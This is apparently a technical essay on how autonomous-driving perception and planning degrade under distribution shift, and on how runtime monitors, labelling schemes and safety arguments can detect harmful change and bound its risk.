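*DRIVE-C* (2026) provides video clips from Michigan with 12 types of camera degradation at five levels of severity. Each degraded clip has a clean counterpart that matches it pixel for pixel, so a developer can measure how much a given fault lowers performance. Because the degradation is artificial, the clips cannot show how quickly a camera on a working taxi deteriorates or which faults tend to appear together.

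People may also change how they behave around driverless cars. Suppose x is a scene with a pedestrian at the kerb, and y is what the pedestrian does next. If people learn that robotaxis always stop, more of them may step out, so y may change even when x is the same. De Candido expects a related effect on highways, where automated cars will not drive exactly like the human drivers in older recordings. Both effects are plausible, but they are predictions rather than measurements.

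### Moving a planner to another city

Researchers have most often measured the drop in performance by testing a system in a new place. The nuScenes dataset is convenient for this because it was recorded in Boston and three districts of Singapore. Besides the change in scenery, traffic in Singapore drives on the left.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a version of the planner SparseDrive that learned only from Boston, which supplies 55.8% of the nuScenes training data. The error is the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took:

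| Test area | Average planning error | Planned paths with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 m | 0.51% |
| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 m | 0.10% |

The planning error rises by between 74% and 116%. The collision rates also rise, but expressing the increase as a multiple would be misleading. The nuScenes validation set has only about 6,000 labelled moments across both cities, so a rate of 0.01% can hardly represent more than one collision.

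The test scenes change with the city, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar streets from that of more difficult ones. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing every model in Boston. The researchers used three systems: the detector StreamPETR, a segmentation network that divides a view from above into labelled areas, and the planner UniAD. They trained one version of each on Singapore alone, one on both cities, and one first on generated images in the style of Boston and then on the real Singapore recordings.

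| Result in Boston | Both cities | Singapore only | Singapore plus generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, average precision | 16.45 | 10.18 | 13.06 |
| Segmentation, overlap with the correct areas | 76.01 | 43.47 | 50.84 |
| Planning error | 0.871 m | 1.045 m | 0.984 m |
| Planned paths with a collision | 0.373% | 0.442% | 0.350% |

Without Boston in the training data, detection is 38% worse and segmentation 43% worse, but planning error is only 20% higher. The smaller change doesn't show that planning is more robust, because the planning test is open-loop, and on ordinary stretches of road a path that continues the car's present motion is often nearly right.

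The collision rates are too noisy to interpret. The version with generated images has a lower rate than the one trained on both cities, and its rate fell further, to 0.333%, when Qian and colleagues removed half of its real training data.

The models trained on both cities also had more than twice as many real examples (28,130 instead of 12,435), but this does not seem to be the main reason for the gap. Halving the real data in the version with generated images reduced detection only from 13.06 to 12.49 and segmentation from 50.84 to 48.78. It is less clear whether the two-city models were tested on scenes they had trained on, because Qian and colleagues describe the test set in one place as all the Boston scenes and in another as held-out scenes. If they were, part of their lead comes from memorizing those scenes.

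The generated images give a rough measure of how much appearance matters, because they change only the look of a scene and keep its lanes and objects in place. When Qian and colleagues generated them from descriptions of Singapore instead of Boston, the detection score was 11.24 and the segmentation score was 46.12. The Boston look therefore accounted for 1.8 points of the 6.3-point gap in detection and 4.7 points of the 32.5-point gap in segmentation. Flaws in the images may hide some of the effect, but road layout, driving on the other side of the road and the mix of road users probably account for much of the rest of the gaps.

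Two other papers support the view that unfamiliarity causes at least part of the loss in planning performance. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) moved a planner from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh, and *RoCA* (2025) tested planners on turns after moving them between Boston and Singapore. Both report better results after the planners were adapted to the new city. The streets were no easier for the adapted planners, so the change of city had caused part of the loss.

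### When the road layout differs

*To Route or to Adapt?* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of road layout than comparisons between cities, which differ in too many other ways. The researchers took a planner trained on four sites, all with paired lanes in opposite directions, and tested it at three other sites, all in Japan. They measured how far each eight-second path moved sideways from the line of the starting lane. The average was 4.5 m at a research campus, 4.8 m in a suburb and 31.9 m in an open park whose roads do not have the paired layout.

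They then continued training on the original four sites, with maps altered by rotating lanes, bending them and removing some boundaries. With a different site-specific component switched on, this version averaged 11.1 m in the park. It had not been trained on the park either, so the unfamiliar geometry is a good candidate for the cause. Rotating the lanes contributed most to the improvement.

The numbers are rough, because there were only 24 test scenes and the standard deviation in the park was as large as the average. A car also has to leave the line of its starting lane to turn a corner, so sideways movement isn't necessarily an error. Two of the other methods Li, Javanmardi and colleagues tried achieved small offsets by planning almost no movement or by ignoring the scene. In a separate test on nuPlan, further training reduced the offsets in unfamiliar cities but made closed-loop driving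 worse. A developer who used such an offset to argue that a planner can cope with a new road layout would also need closed-loop results.

### Predicting lane changes on another highway

The largest measured fall in performance comes from a simpler task. De Candido trained networks to recognise from three seconds of movement whether a vehicle is about to change lanes. The input is speeds, accelerations and distances to neighbouring vehicles, with no camera images. The five possible answers are a left or right change within three seconds, a left or right change three to six seconds away, and no change.

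The recordings came from highD, a German motorway dataset, and NGSIM, an American one. Both could fit an ODD such as "highways in daylight with clear lane markings", but vehicles in highD drive faster and those in NGSIM are closer together. Lane changes make up 12.6% of the scenarios extracted from highD and 3.3% of those from NGSIM. In highD, changes to the right are slightly more common than changes to the left, while in NGSIM three times as many changes are to the left as to the right.

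De Candido removed the difference in frequency by using equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and lane-keeping scenarios. A network trained to tell which dataset a scenario came from was still right 97% of the time. When De Candido split either dataset in half, the network did no better than chance at telling the halves apart.

De Candido then trained ten network designs on each dataset and tested them on both. Almost all of the networks trained on highD were right more than 95% of the time on new highD scenarios, but all were right less than 35% of the time on NGSIM. Accuracy fell by 72% on average, leaving about one answer in four correct. The networks were therefore nearly useless on the American highway, since a program that always answered "no change" would score between 20% and 33%, depending on how many of the test sequences show lane keeping.

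When networks trained on NGSIM were tested on highD, the average fall was only 25%. This does not make NGSIM the better training set for safety, because these networks were already much less accurate on NGSIM itself. They had learned from 1,500 balanced scenarios, compared with 6,822 for highD.

De Candido concludes that the datasets differ by a concept shift as well as a covariate shift, because left changes in one dataset look different from left changes in the other. That is a difference in p(x | y), and it does not establish that the same three seconds of movement would indicate a different manoeuvre in Germany than in America. That is still possible, because the highD recordings contain no slip roads or ending lanes. Drivers there change lanes mostly because they want to, and a driver who has to reach an exit may behave differently beforehand.

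Whatever the mixture, the result shows that a reviewer who relies on an ODD description could fail to anticipate the fall in performance, because both datasets could satisfy every item on a list of weather, light and road type.

### Weather and light

Sahu and Carlan's tests with artificial fog and snow have already shown that weather can cause large losses in performance. These losses need not be proportional to the change in conditions. In *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, Sikar and Garcez (2024) brightened the images given to a small steering network by adding a constant to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The network still followed the reference steering with 40 added, barely followed it with 80, and no longer steered with 120. They put the limit of safe operation between 40 and 80. This was a toy system in a game engine, so the numbers do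 not apply to a real car, but a developer who had tested only small changes in brightness would have missed the failure.

Artificial changes are popular because everything else in the image stays the same, and earlier work relied on them heavily. The earlier benchmarks that Qian and colleagues list include SHIFT, a 2022 synthetic driving dataset for systems that adapt continuously. *Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System* (2024) used the CARLA simulator to produce 2,192 image sets with altered light, weather, season or camera, for networks that recognise traffic signs.

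Tests in real weather are more relevant but harder to interpret. *DriveFlow* (2025) trained the detector BEVDet4D on recordings without rain and tested it in rain and at night. Real rain also brings umbrellas and wet reflections, and it changes who is on the street. The measured drop in performance therefore combines the effects of covariate shift and prior shift, as it would in service. The combination can even hide a weakness, as it did on the snowy streets studied by Gauerhof and colleagues, where a pedestrian detector missed fewer distant pedestrians than usual.

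### The same place over the years

Nearly all these experiments compare places, weather or artificial changes, so they are only a proxy for gradual change over time. They may exaggerate that change, because a street in Boston changes far less in a year than it differs from a street in Singapore. They may also understate it, because they cannot include kinds of vehicle that nobody has built yet. A developer therefore cannot divide De Candido's 72% by a number of years to get an annual loss.

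A direct test would keep the place and the camera fixed and let time pass. Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues did this in *Seasons in Drift*, using a thermal surveillance camera for eight months. The performance of the detection methods they tested varied most closely with temperature, humidity, time of day and the amount of activity in the scene. The successor dataset, *LTDv2* (2025), has more than a million frames from nine months, with almost seven million labels. Neither dataset covers a full year, so neither has a second winter to compare with the first. A decline between summer and winter could be lasting drift, or it could disappear by the following summer.

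Longer records exist outside driving. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) examined networks that classify satellite images from different years. One fine-tuned network stayed acceptable for an average of 5.1 years after training, and most methods showed clear drift after about six. Both periods depend on the researchers' thresholds for "acceptable" and "drift". Land use also changes at a different pace from street traffic, so these results can't be used to estimate how long a robotaxi's perception software stays fit for use.

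The method would transfer to driving more easily than the numbers. *Drift Happens* (2026) divides a dataset into periods and trains one model on everything up to the end of each. It then fills in a table

M_ij = performance of the model trained up to period i on data from period j.

When i and j are equal, this is the usual test on held-out data from the training period. According to the paper, a model can do well on this test and still fail on later data.

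In an invented example, a fleet has recorded the same streets from 2023 to 2025. A model trained on data up to 2023 scores 90 on held-out recordings from 2023 and 84 on those from 2025, a fall of six points. A model trained on data up to 2025 scores 86 on the same 2025 recordings, only two points higher than the older model. The other four points of the fall may reflect harder driving conditions in 2025, perhaps more roadworks or rain. The newer model also has more training data, so even the two-point gap may overstate the effect of outdated training data. The developer can check this by training both models on equal amounts of data.

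## How soon can a harmful change be noticed?

A comparison of old and new models shows how much performance has fallen, but only after somebody has recorded and labelled new data. By then the cars may have driven for months on changed roads. To support the persistence claim, a developer also needs monitors that raise an alarm while the cars are in service. A monitor can have one of three tasks:

- *Flagging an unfamiliar input:* is this image unlike the training data?
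- *Detecting a changed stream:* do this month's inputs, taken together, differ from the training data?
- *Detecting a fall in performance:* does the system make more mistakes than it did at release?

Doing one of these tasks well does not guarantee doing the others well. The grass-covered van is an unfamiliar input, but a single van hardly changes the stream of inputs, and the car passes it safely. The spread of e-scooters changes the stream even though each e-scooter looks familiar. The new Highway Code rule on waiting pedestrians did not change the images, but it made the old response wrong.

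### Scoring a single image

Out-of-distribution detection is the usual name for flagging inputs unlike the training data. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, compared many ways of doing it on street images. Their most successful version has four steps:

1. A large network, already trained on varied images, turns each training image into a list of 768 numbers, its features f.
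2. A second network, called a normalising flow, learns a reversible function g that maps these features onto a standard normal distribution. This gives the density of the features, p(f) = N(g(f); 0, I) · |det J|, where J is the matrix of derivatives of g.
3. The researchers set a threshold that 95% of familiar images exceed.
4. The monitor computes log p(f) for each new image and flags the image if the result is below the threshold.

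At this setting, the monitor flagged 84% of images with hazards on the road, 96% of images in real snow and 65% in real rain. It flagged nearly all images with artificial raindrops on the lens, so a developer who had tested only artificial rain would have overestimated how well it detects real rain. The hazard images and the familiar images come from different datasets, so the monitor may have flagged the hazard images partly because the streets looked different.

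Other monitors score every pixel in order to outline the unknown object. *OoDDINO* (2025) and *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) list results for many of them. The table shows how much ordinary input each monitor flags at the stated detection rate:

| Monitor | What it has to find | Share found | Ordinary input flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keser and colleagues | Images with road hazards | 84% | 5% of images |
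| Keser and colleagues | Images in real rain | 65% | 5% of images |
| *OoDDINO* | Unknown objects, Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 95% of pixels | 0.06% of pixels |
| Simple confidence score | Unknown objects, Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 95% of pixels | 10.36% of pixels |
| Best listed method | Unknown objects, RoadAnomaly (60 images) | 95% of pixels | 2.11% of pixels |
| Worst listed method | Unknown objects, RoadAnomaly (60 images) | 95% of pixels | 61.55% of pixels |

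Both kinds of study report a rate called FPR95, but they use it to measure opposite errors. Keser and colleagues use it for the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor accepts, while the pixel studies use it for the share of ordinary pixels that the monitor flags. The rates also depend heavily on the test set. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an improvement over an earlier method of 24.52 percentage points on one benchmark and 2.43 on another.

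Even the low rates are high for a car in service. At ten images per second, a 5% false alarm rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average. If one image in 1,000 contains a hazard and the monitor flags 84% of those, it raises about 60 false alarms for each correct alarm. In a two-megapixel image, 0.06% of the pixels is about 1,200, enough to form a false object the size of a distant pedestrian.

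### Unfamiliar images and missed people

The larger problem is that a detector can miss a person in an ordinary image. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested how well several scores predict such misses on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs rather than driving scenes. It measured the probability that a score ranks an image with a missed person as riskier than one with no missed person, so guessing gives 50%. Three unfamiliarity scores reached only 52.5% to 54.3%.

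A monitor trained on labelled examples of the detector's failures reached 92.9%. It compares the detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose network and flags the image if they do not match. When the monitor was allowed to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% without the monitor. Replacing the comparison with an ordinary classifier lowered the 84.5% only to 83.7%, so most of the gain seems to come from the labelled failures and the extra features.

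People in the rejected images still need other protection, and the monitor can go out of date. On images with rain, snow or fog, the monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to only 71.4%.

Unfamiliarity is more informative when the whole scene has changed. Keser and colleagues took a network trained on European streets and tested it on Indian ones. When they kept only the most familiar quarter of the images, the overlap between predicted and correct areas rose from 43.58% to 49.38%. The network still did badly on that quarter, so a familiar-looking image is weak evidence that the output is right.

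Overall accuracy can also be a misleading measure of a monitor. In *TRIM* (2026), a lidar detector made errors in 918 of 6,019 nuScenes frames, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 85% of frames. A developer should report the alarm rate separately for frames with and without errors.

### Comparing service data with training data

A test on a batch of inputs can detect a change too small to notice in one image, but it cannot run until the batch has been collected. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found this trade-off in aerial and satellite images.

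Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, proposed a simple test of this kind. For one feature, such as brightness, let F(v) be the share of inputs with a value of at most v. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between training and service data:

D = max over v of |F_train(v) − F_service(v)|.

If 20% of the training images but 50% of the recent ones are darker than some value, D is at least 0.3. The system carries on if D is small and collects more data if D is slightly too large. If D is much too large, it switches to an alternative, such as asking the driver to take over, though a robotaxi can't do this because it has no driver.

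*Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) calculates that 91 samples are needed to tell two sets of simulated driving data apart. The paper therefore uses a batch of 120 frames, rounded up from 91, which is four seconds of driving at 30 frames per second. But if the correlation between frames is 0.5, the formula for repeated frames implies that 120 frames carry about as much information as two independent ones.

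A batch this small would also not reveal the spread of e-scooters. With 120 independent samples and a large training set, D exceeds 0.12 by chance in one batch out of 20. The growth of e-scooters from 0.1% to 3% can change D by at most 0.029, even if e-scooters look like nothing else on the road. About 2,200 independent samples are needed to bring the level that D exceeds by chance this often down to 0.029. With a million samples, that level falls to 0.0014, and a slightly sunnier month will trigger an alarm. The threshold therefore has to reflect how large a change must be to do harm, as well as whether the change is real.

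*SafeML* includes an example in which the distance measures fail. On an artificial dataset with two features, five measures gave accuracy estimates of between 76% and 99% for a classifier whose true average accuracy was 59%. The two classes had the same mean and variance on each feature, so comparing one feature at a time revealed little. Such a comparison could also miss a change on the road. If schools finish later, more children walk home at dusk, even though the number of children and the hours of dusk driving stay the same.

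The evidence from driving is limited. In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach in training autonomous driving vehicles*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist conclude that the method works on complex driving data and that a vehicle could use it to check itself constantly. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* shows larger distances for artificially corrupted images of traffic signs and people, but gives no alarm rates.

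### Testing every week without constant false alarms

If a developer runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%. A sequential test instead limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) describes one type, which works like a series of fair bets.

Suppose the monitor ranks each new image by how unfamiliar it is. If nothing has changed, one image in ten falls in the most unfamiliar tenth. Imagine a gambler whose stake starts at 1, doubles whenever an image falls in that tenth and shrinks by a ninth otherwise. The bet is fair because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so if nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the monitor runs. If rain raises the share of very unfamiliar images to 30%, the stake grows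 by about 13% per image and typically reaches 20 after about 24 images.

This guarantee assumes that the images would arrive in random order if nothing had changed. Frames from one drive do not, so the developer should sample them far apart, perhaps one per trip. The alarm also does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so the first snow of winter will set it off whether or not the car drives well in snow.

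Requiring several tests to agree can also reduce false alarms. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) raises an alarm only when three tests all detect a change, and accepts a short delay as a result. That suits its purpose of deciding when to update a model of vehicle software data, but for a car approaching a pedestrian, a delay may be worse than a false alarm.

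### Checking outcomes

To find out whether performance has fallen, a developer has to compare what the system did with what it should have done. Several sources of evidence are available in service:

- *Disagreement between sensors.* The lidar may report a solid object where the camera detector finds nothing. This check is immediate and needs no labels, but it reveals nothing when both sensors miss the object or when both locate a child and the software labels the child as an adult.
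- *Hard braking.* A rise in hard braking per 1,000 miles may mean that the car detects hazards late. A fall is ambiguous, because a car does not brake for a hazard it never detects.
- *Requests for remote assistance.* These rise when the car is unsure, not when it is confidently wrong. They also change whenever the company changes the rule for asking.
- *Hindsight.* Once the car is close enough to detect a pedestrian, software can go back through the recording and check whether the detector missed the same person at 50 m.
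- *Labelled samples.* People check a selection of recordings. This is slow, but it is the most direct measurement of the error rate.

Forecasts of other vehicles' movements are easier to check, because a few seconds later the car can observe where each vehicle went. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, monitor these forecast errors with a method called CUSUM. Let f be the usual distribution of the errors and g the distribution after a harmful change. The monitor updates a running total with each new error ε:

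S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln(g(ε_t) ÷ f(ε_t))).

The monitor keeps a running total that rises with errors more typical of the changed state and falls with ordinary ones. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Because the total never falls below zero, a long period of good performance doesn't delay the alarm.

Forecasts are usually less accurate in busy traffic than on an open highway, so a single error threshold is too strict in traffic and too lax on the highway. Guo and Su therefore use separate error distributions for easy and difficult moments. In a simulation where the car moves between the two, this reduced the average delay in detecting a change from 18.7 to 11.2 steps, with about 2,200 steps between false alarms. At nuScenes' annotation rate of two steps per second, the delay is 5.6 seconds and a false alarm occurs about every 19 minutes.

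When the monitor had less information about the changed errors, the delay rose from 8.2 to 12.4 steps, while the false alarm rate stayed between 0.034 and 0.036. By Guo and Su's definition, a rate of 0.034 means a false alarm every 29 steps. That does not match the 2,200, so this figure probably measures something else. They also created the changes artificially, by altering recorded movements to cause large errors. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) instead tests its monitor on real changes of city and weather.

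### When labels are scarce

For many errors, nobody knows the right answer until a person has labelled the recording. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict where the main one makes large errors, and raises an alarm when the share of inputs with high predicted error grows significantly. The tests use data such as house prices and bicycle hire. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the second model does not wrongly flag more inputs in service than it did beforehand. This is hard to check without labels, and the second model, like the first, learned from data collected before the change.

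*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption by adding a few true labels. Suppose an automatic labeller estimates that the detector missed 2.0% of pedestrians in 100,000 encounters. In another 500 encounters, which people also label, the labeller's estimate is 2.2% and the people find 3.0%. The labeller's estimate is therefore 0.8 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate for the 100,000 encounters is 2.8%. The corrected estimate is right on average however poor the labeller is, but a poor labeller makes it less precise.

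The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the average error rate since release exceeds the original rate by more than a set tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds over the whole period of service. But an average since release reacts slowly to a late change. If the miss rate is 1% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 3%, the average takes 17 more weeks to rise by half a percentage point, even with perfect labels. A developer can avoid this delay by using CUSUM or by restarting the average regularly, though restarting creates more chances for a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on image classification, language models and telecommunications, not on driving.

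### The delay for a rare class

Suppose the detector missed 1% of wheelchair users at release and now misses 3%. For a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of labelled encounters needed is about

n = ((1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀))²,

where p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.03. This gives about 240. An exact calculation with whole numbers of misses gives about 260, with an alarm at the sixth miss. Both figures assume that the developer knows the original 1% precisely. If that rate comes from a sample no larger than the new one, each sample needs about 600 encounters.

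If one road user in 100,000 uses a wheelchair, the fleet has to pass about 24 million road users to meet 240 wheelchair users. If each car passes 5,000 road users a day, a figure chosen for illustration, ten cars need 480 days, 100 cars need 48 days and 1,000 cars need about five days.

A larger fleet shortens the delay before the alarm but does not reduce the harm done by then. At a 3% miss rate, the detector misses about seven wheelchair users in 240 encounters instead of two or three, whether those encounters take five days or 480.

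Labelling can take much longer than driving. If people check 10,000 randomly chosen road users a day, they find one wheelchair user every ten days and need more than six years to find 240. Targeted labelling avoids this delay by using software to search the recordings for likely wheelchair users. If one in ten of these candidates is a wheelchair user, people have to check only 2,400 to find 240.

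But the search may miss the same people the detector misses. Suppose it finds 90% of the wheelchair users the detector found and 30% of those the detector missed. A true miss rate of 3% then looks like 1.0%, and a developer who compares it with the original 1% will see no change. The developer should search with a different sensor or a separate model, and measure the original rate in the same way.

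A developer can also combine similar classes, or count a more common kind of error:

| What the developer counts | Labelled encounters | Road users passed |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in one rare class | 240 | 24 million |
| Misses in ten equally rare classes, all of which worsen | 240 | 2.4 million |
| Misses in ten equally rare classes, only one of which worsens | 16,300 | 163 million |
| Late detections in one rare class, rising from 10% to 20% | 70 | 7 million |

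Pooling the classes helps if they fail for a shared reason, such as an ageing camera. If only wheelchair users are affected, the pooled miss rate rises from 1% to 1.2%, and pooling makes the delay in noticing the change almost seven times as long. But testing each class separately multiplies false alarms, just as testing weekly does. Monitoring late detections is a better choice if they become more common before outright misses do, which the developer would have to show.

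### What the car can do on an alarm

Research on monitors covers the response in much less detail. Zimmermann and colleagues mention a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping, or a call to a human operator. Guo and Su leave the response to future work.

The right response depends on how likely the alarm is to be genuine. Let π be that probability, h the expected harm of carrying on if it is genuine, and s the expected harm of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile only if

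π · h > s.

With 60 false alarms for each genuine one, h has to be about 60 times s. Slowing down usually does less harm than stopping, so weaker evidence can justify it. A slower car needs less distance to stop, and its detector gets more images of each person before the car reaches them.

An alarm has to come early enough for the car or its developer to respond. A car at 50 km/h travels 56 m in the four seconds it takes to fill the 120-frame batch. A batch test is fast enough to make the car drive slowly through heavy rain, but responding to a child who steps out ahead requires an alarm triggered by a single image or by disagreement between sensors. A fleet-wide alarm about wheelchair users comes too late for any one encounter, but the developer can respond by lowering speeds or withdrawing the cars from some streets until a new version is ready.

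Stopping can also be dangerous. On a motorway, a driver at 30 m/s with a one-second reaction time needs about 94 m to stop. If a bend hides a stationary robotaxi until the driver is 80 m away, the driver will hit it unless they steer around it. A car should also not stop on a level crossing, in a tunnel or in the path of an ambulance. Pulling over avoids some of these dangers, but the car has to check that the roadside is clear, possibly with the same detector that caused the alarm. The stopping manoeuvre therefore needs sensors or software that do not share the suspected fault, and the planner needs to identify safe stopping places along the route before an alarm occurs.

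A remote operator can recognise a strange object that the network can't, but usually not in time to prevent a collision, so the car has to be in a safe state while it waits. The number of operators also limits this option. If 1,000 cars each raise a false alarm every 19 minutes, as in Guo and Su's simulation, and each call takes two minutes, more than 100 operators are busy with false alarms at any moment.

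## How can safety next year be argued from data gathered last year?

A monitor can tell a developer that something has changed. To defend the persistence claim, the developer must also argue that the total risk stays acceptable while people find and fix the problem. The argument needs five premises:

1. *Starting point:* the risk was acceptable in the environment where the developer tested the system.
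2. *Pace:* the changes that matter are slow, or the developer can foresee them.
3. *Notice:* the developer notices a harmful change within a stated time.
4. *Containment:* the operator then reduces the cars' exposure to the change until a remedy works.
5. *Remedy:* the remedy does not spoil what worked before.

The argument can still hold if last year's data become wrong, as long as the developer notices before the error does much harm. The harm the error does before the developer notices it depends on four quantities.

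### The risk that one change adds

Let λ be the number of encounters per mile with the changed situation and Δq the rise in the probability that the car handles one wrongly. Let c be the expected harm when it does, and m the number of miles the fleet drives before the response takes effect. The change then adds an expected harm of

ΔH = λ · Δq · c · m.

If a situation becomes more common but no harder, the extra encounters per mile replace λ and the existing error rate replaces Δq.

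Suppose that low, seated scooters become popular in a city where 1,000 robotaxis each drive 200 miles a day. All the numbers here are invented. A car meets one such scooter every 50 miles, so λ = 0.02. The probability of a crash in each encounter rises by one in 100,000, and a crash causes 0.2 serious injuries on average. The company needs 30 days to notice, five to decide what to do and 25 to release a remedy. In those 60 days, the fleet drives 12 million miles, so

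ΔH = 0.02 × 0.00001 × 0.2 × 12,000,000 = 0.48 serious injuries,

from an expected 2.4 crashes.

| What the company does before the remedy is ready | Added crashes | Added serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Drives as before for all 60 days | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| Avoids 80% of the encounters from day 35 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| Withdraws every car on day 35 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| Notices on day 10 and avoids 80% of the encounters from day 15 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

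The company cannot control how many people buy scooters, but it can lower λ by choosing other streets and hours, and lower Δq and c by driving more slowly. At 20 mph, a car has 44% of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph. The company controls m most directly, because it can take cars off the road. But it has no reason to do so until it notices the problem, and in this example noticing sooner prevents more injuries than withdrawing the whole fleet later.

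Counting crashes would not give reliable warning within 30 days, because only 1.2 are expected in that time, with a 30% chance of none. The company has to count something more frequent, such as late detections among the 120,000 scooters its cars meet in a month.

A smaller fleet reduces only the harm done after the alarm, because the monitor raises the alarm after the same number of encounters whatever the fleet's size. Over the 30 days it takes to decide and release the remedy, 100 cars drive 0.6 million miles instead of 6 million, so the total number of crashes before and after the alarm falls from 2.4 to about 1.3.

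The calculation assumes that all the scooters appear at once. If they spread steadily from none to the full number over the 60 days, the harm would be half as large. Ten such changes in a year would cause 4.8 serious injuries, so the risk at release has to be far enough below the acceptable level to leave room for them.

### Objections to the premises

A developer can rarely measure the starting risk directly. Kalra and Paddock's calculation showed that no company can drive enough miles before launch to measure a death rate as low as that of human drivers. An overall figure can also hide a higher risk to one group. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, defines a risk as unreasonable if its overall level is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services. A robotaxi's risk could be acceptable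 under that definition even if the robotaxi endangers wheelchair users more than human drivers do.

The developer can respond by reporting each slice separately, combining driving with other evidence, and starting in an easy ODD. Burton (2023), in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, recommends starting simply and making the environment and the task more complex only as confidence grows.

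The premise that driving conditions change slowly has clear counterexamples. A lockdown empties the streets within days, and a new vehicle can go on sale everywhere at once. No study has yet measured how fast a driving network's performance declines on the same streets, so there is no agreed value for "slow". However, a change only has to be slow compared with the developers' response. Developers can follow draft laws, roadworks permits and vehicle sales to learn of many changes before their cars meet them. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) introduced a similar duty for automated valet parking, where the operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. This is easier in a car park, whose owner plans most of the changes, than in a city. For sudden changes that nobody announces, the argument depends on how cautiously the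 car treats unfamiliar things.

A lack of alarms is weak evidence that no harmful change has occurred if the monitor overlooks the same people as the detector. To test this, the developer can train a copy of the network without any wheelchair users, run it on stored recordings and count how many wheelchair users go by before the monitor raises an alarm. If a class is so rare that the real delay would be years, the premise that harmful changes will be noticed in time fails for that class. The car then needs a rule that works without recognising the class, such as slowing down near any person. Burton suggests a similar simplification, requiring the car to detect all obstacles, human or not.

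Containment is difficult because withdrawing cars costs money and the evidence is usually ambiguous when acting on it would help most. It can also cause harm, because passengers who switch to ordinary taxis face more risk if the robotaxis are safer on average than human drivers. Both problems are smaller if the company writes down before launch which measurement will trigger which restriction, and keeps the restriction narrow. In the scooter example, avoiding 80% of the encounters achieves most of what a full withdrawal would, and most passengers keep their service.

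Finally, retraining can change every parameter of a network, so fixing how the car responds to scooters may alter how it responds to lorries. For example, when Wang and colleagues retrained a planner on rebalanced data, it improved overall but got worse at following another vehicle. The developer has to test the new version again and release it in stages, but such tests are much better at finding common faults than rare ones.

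### What a safe record proves

Miles driven without a death are evidence about future safety only when combined with assumptions. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Kizito Salako, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and others have worked on conservative Bayesian inference, a method that makes these assumptions explicit.

In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor states a prior, a probability distribution over the possible death rates, and updates it with the record. If the record contains no deaths, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify the prior's exact shape. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask for less than a full prior. The assessor states a confidence θ that the death rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable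 answer.

Suppose the developer wants to claim that the death rate is at most p, where p is higher than ε. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The least favourable prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining probability just above p. Of the systems that fail the claim, one just above p is the hardest to expose because it causes the fewest deaths.

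Zhao and colleagues use the human death rate from Kalra and Paddock's study, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, as p. Their engineering goal is a hundred times lower. These are the miles without a death that the formula requires for 95% confidence:

| Confidence beforehand that the car meets the goal | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

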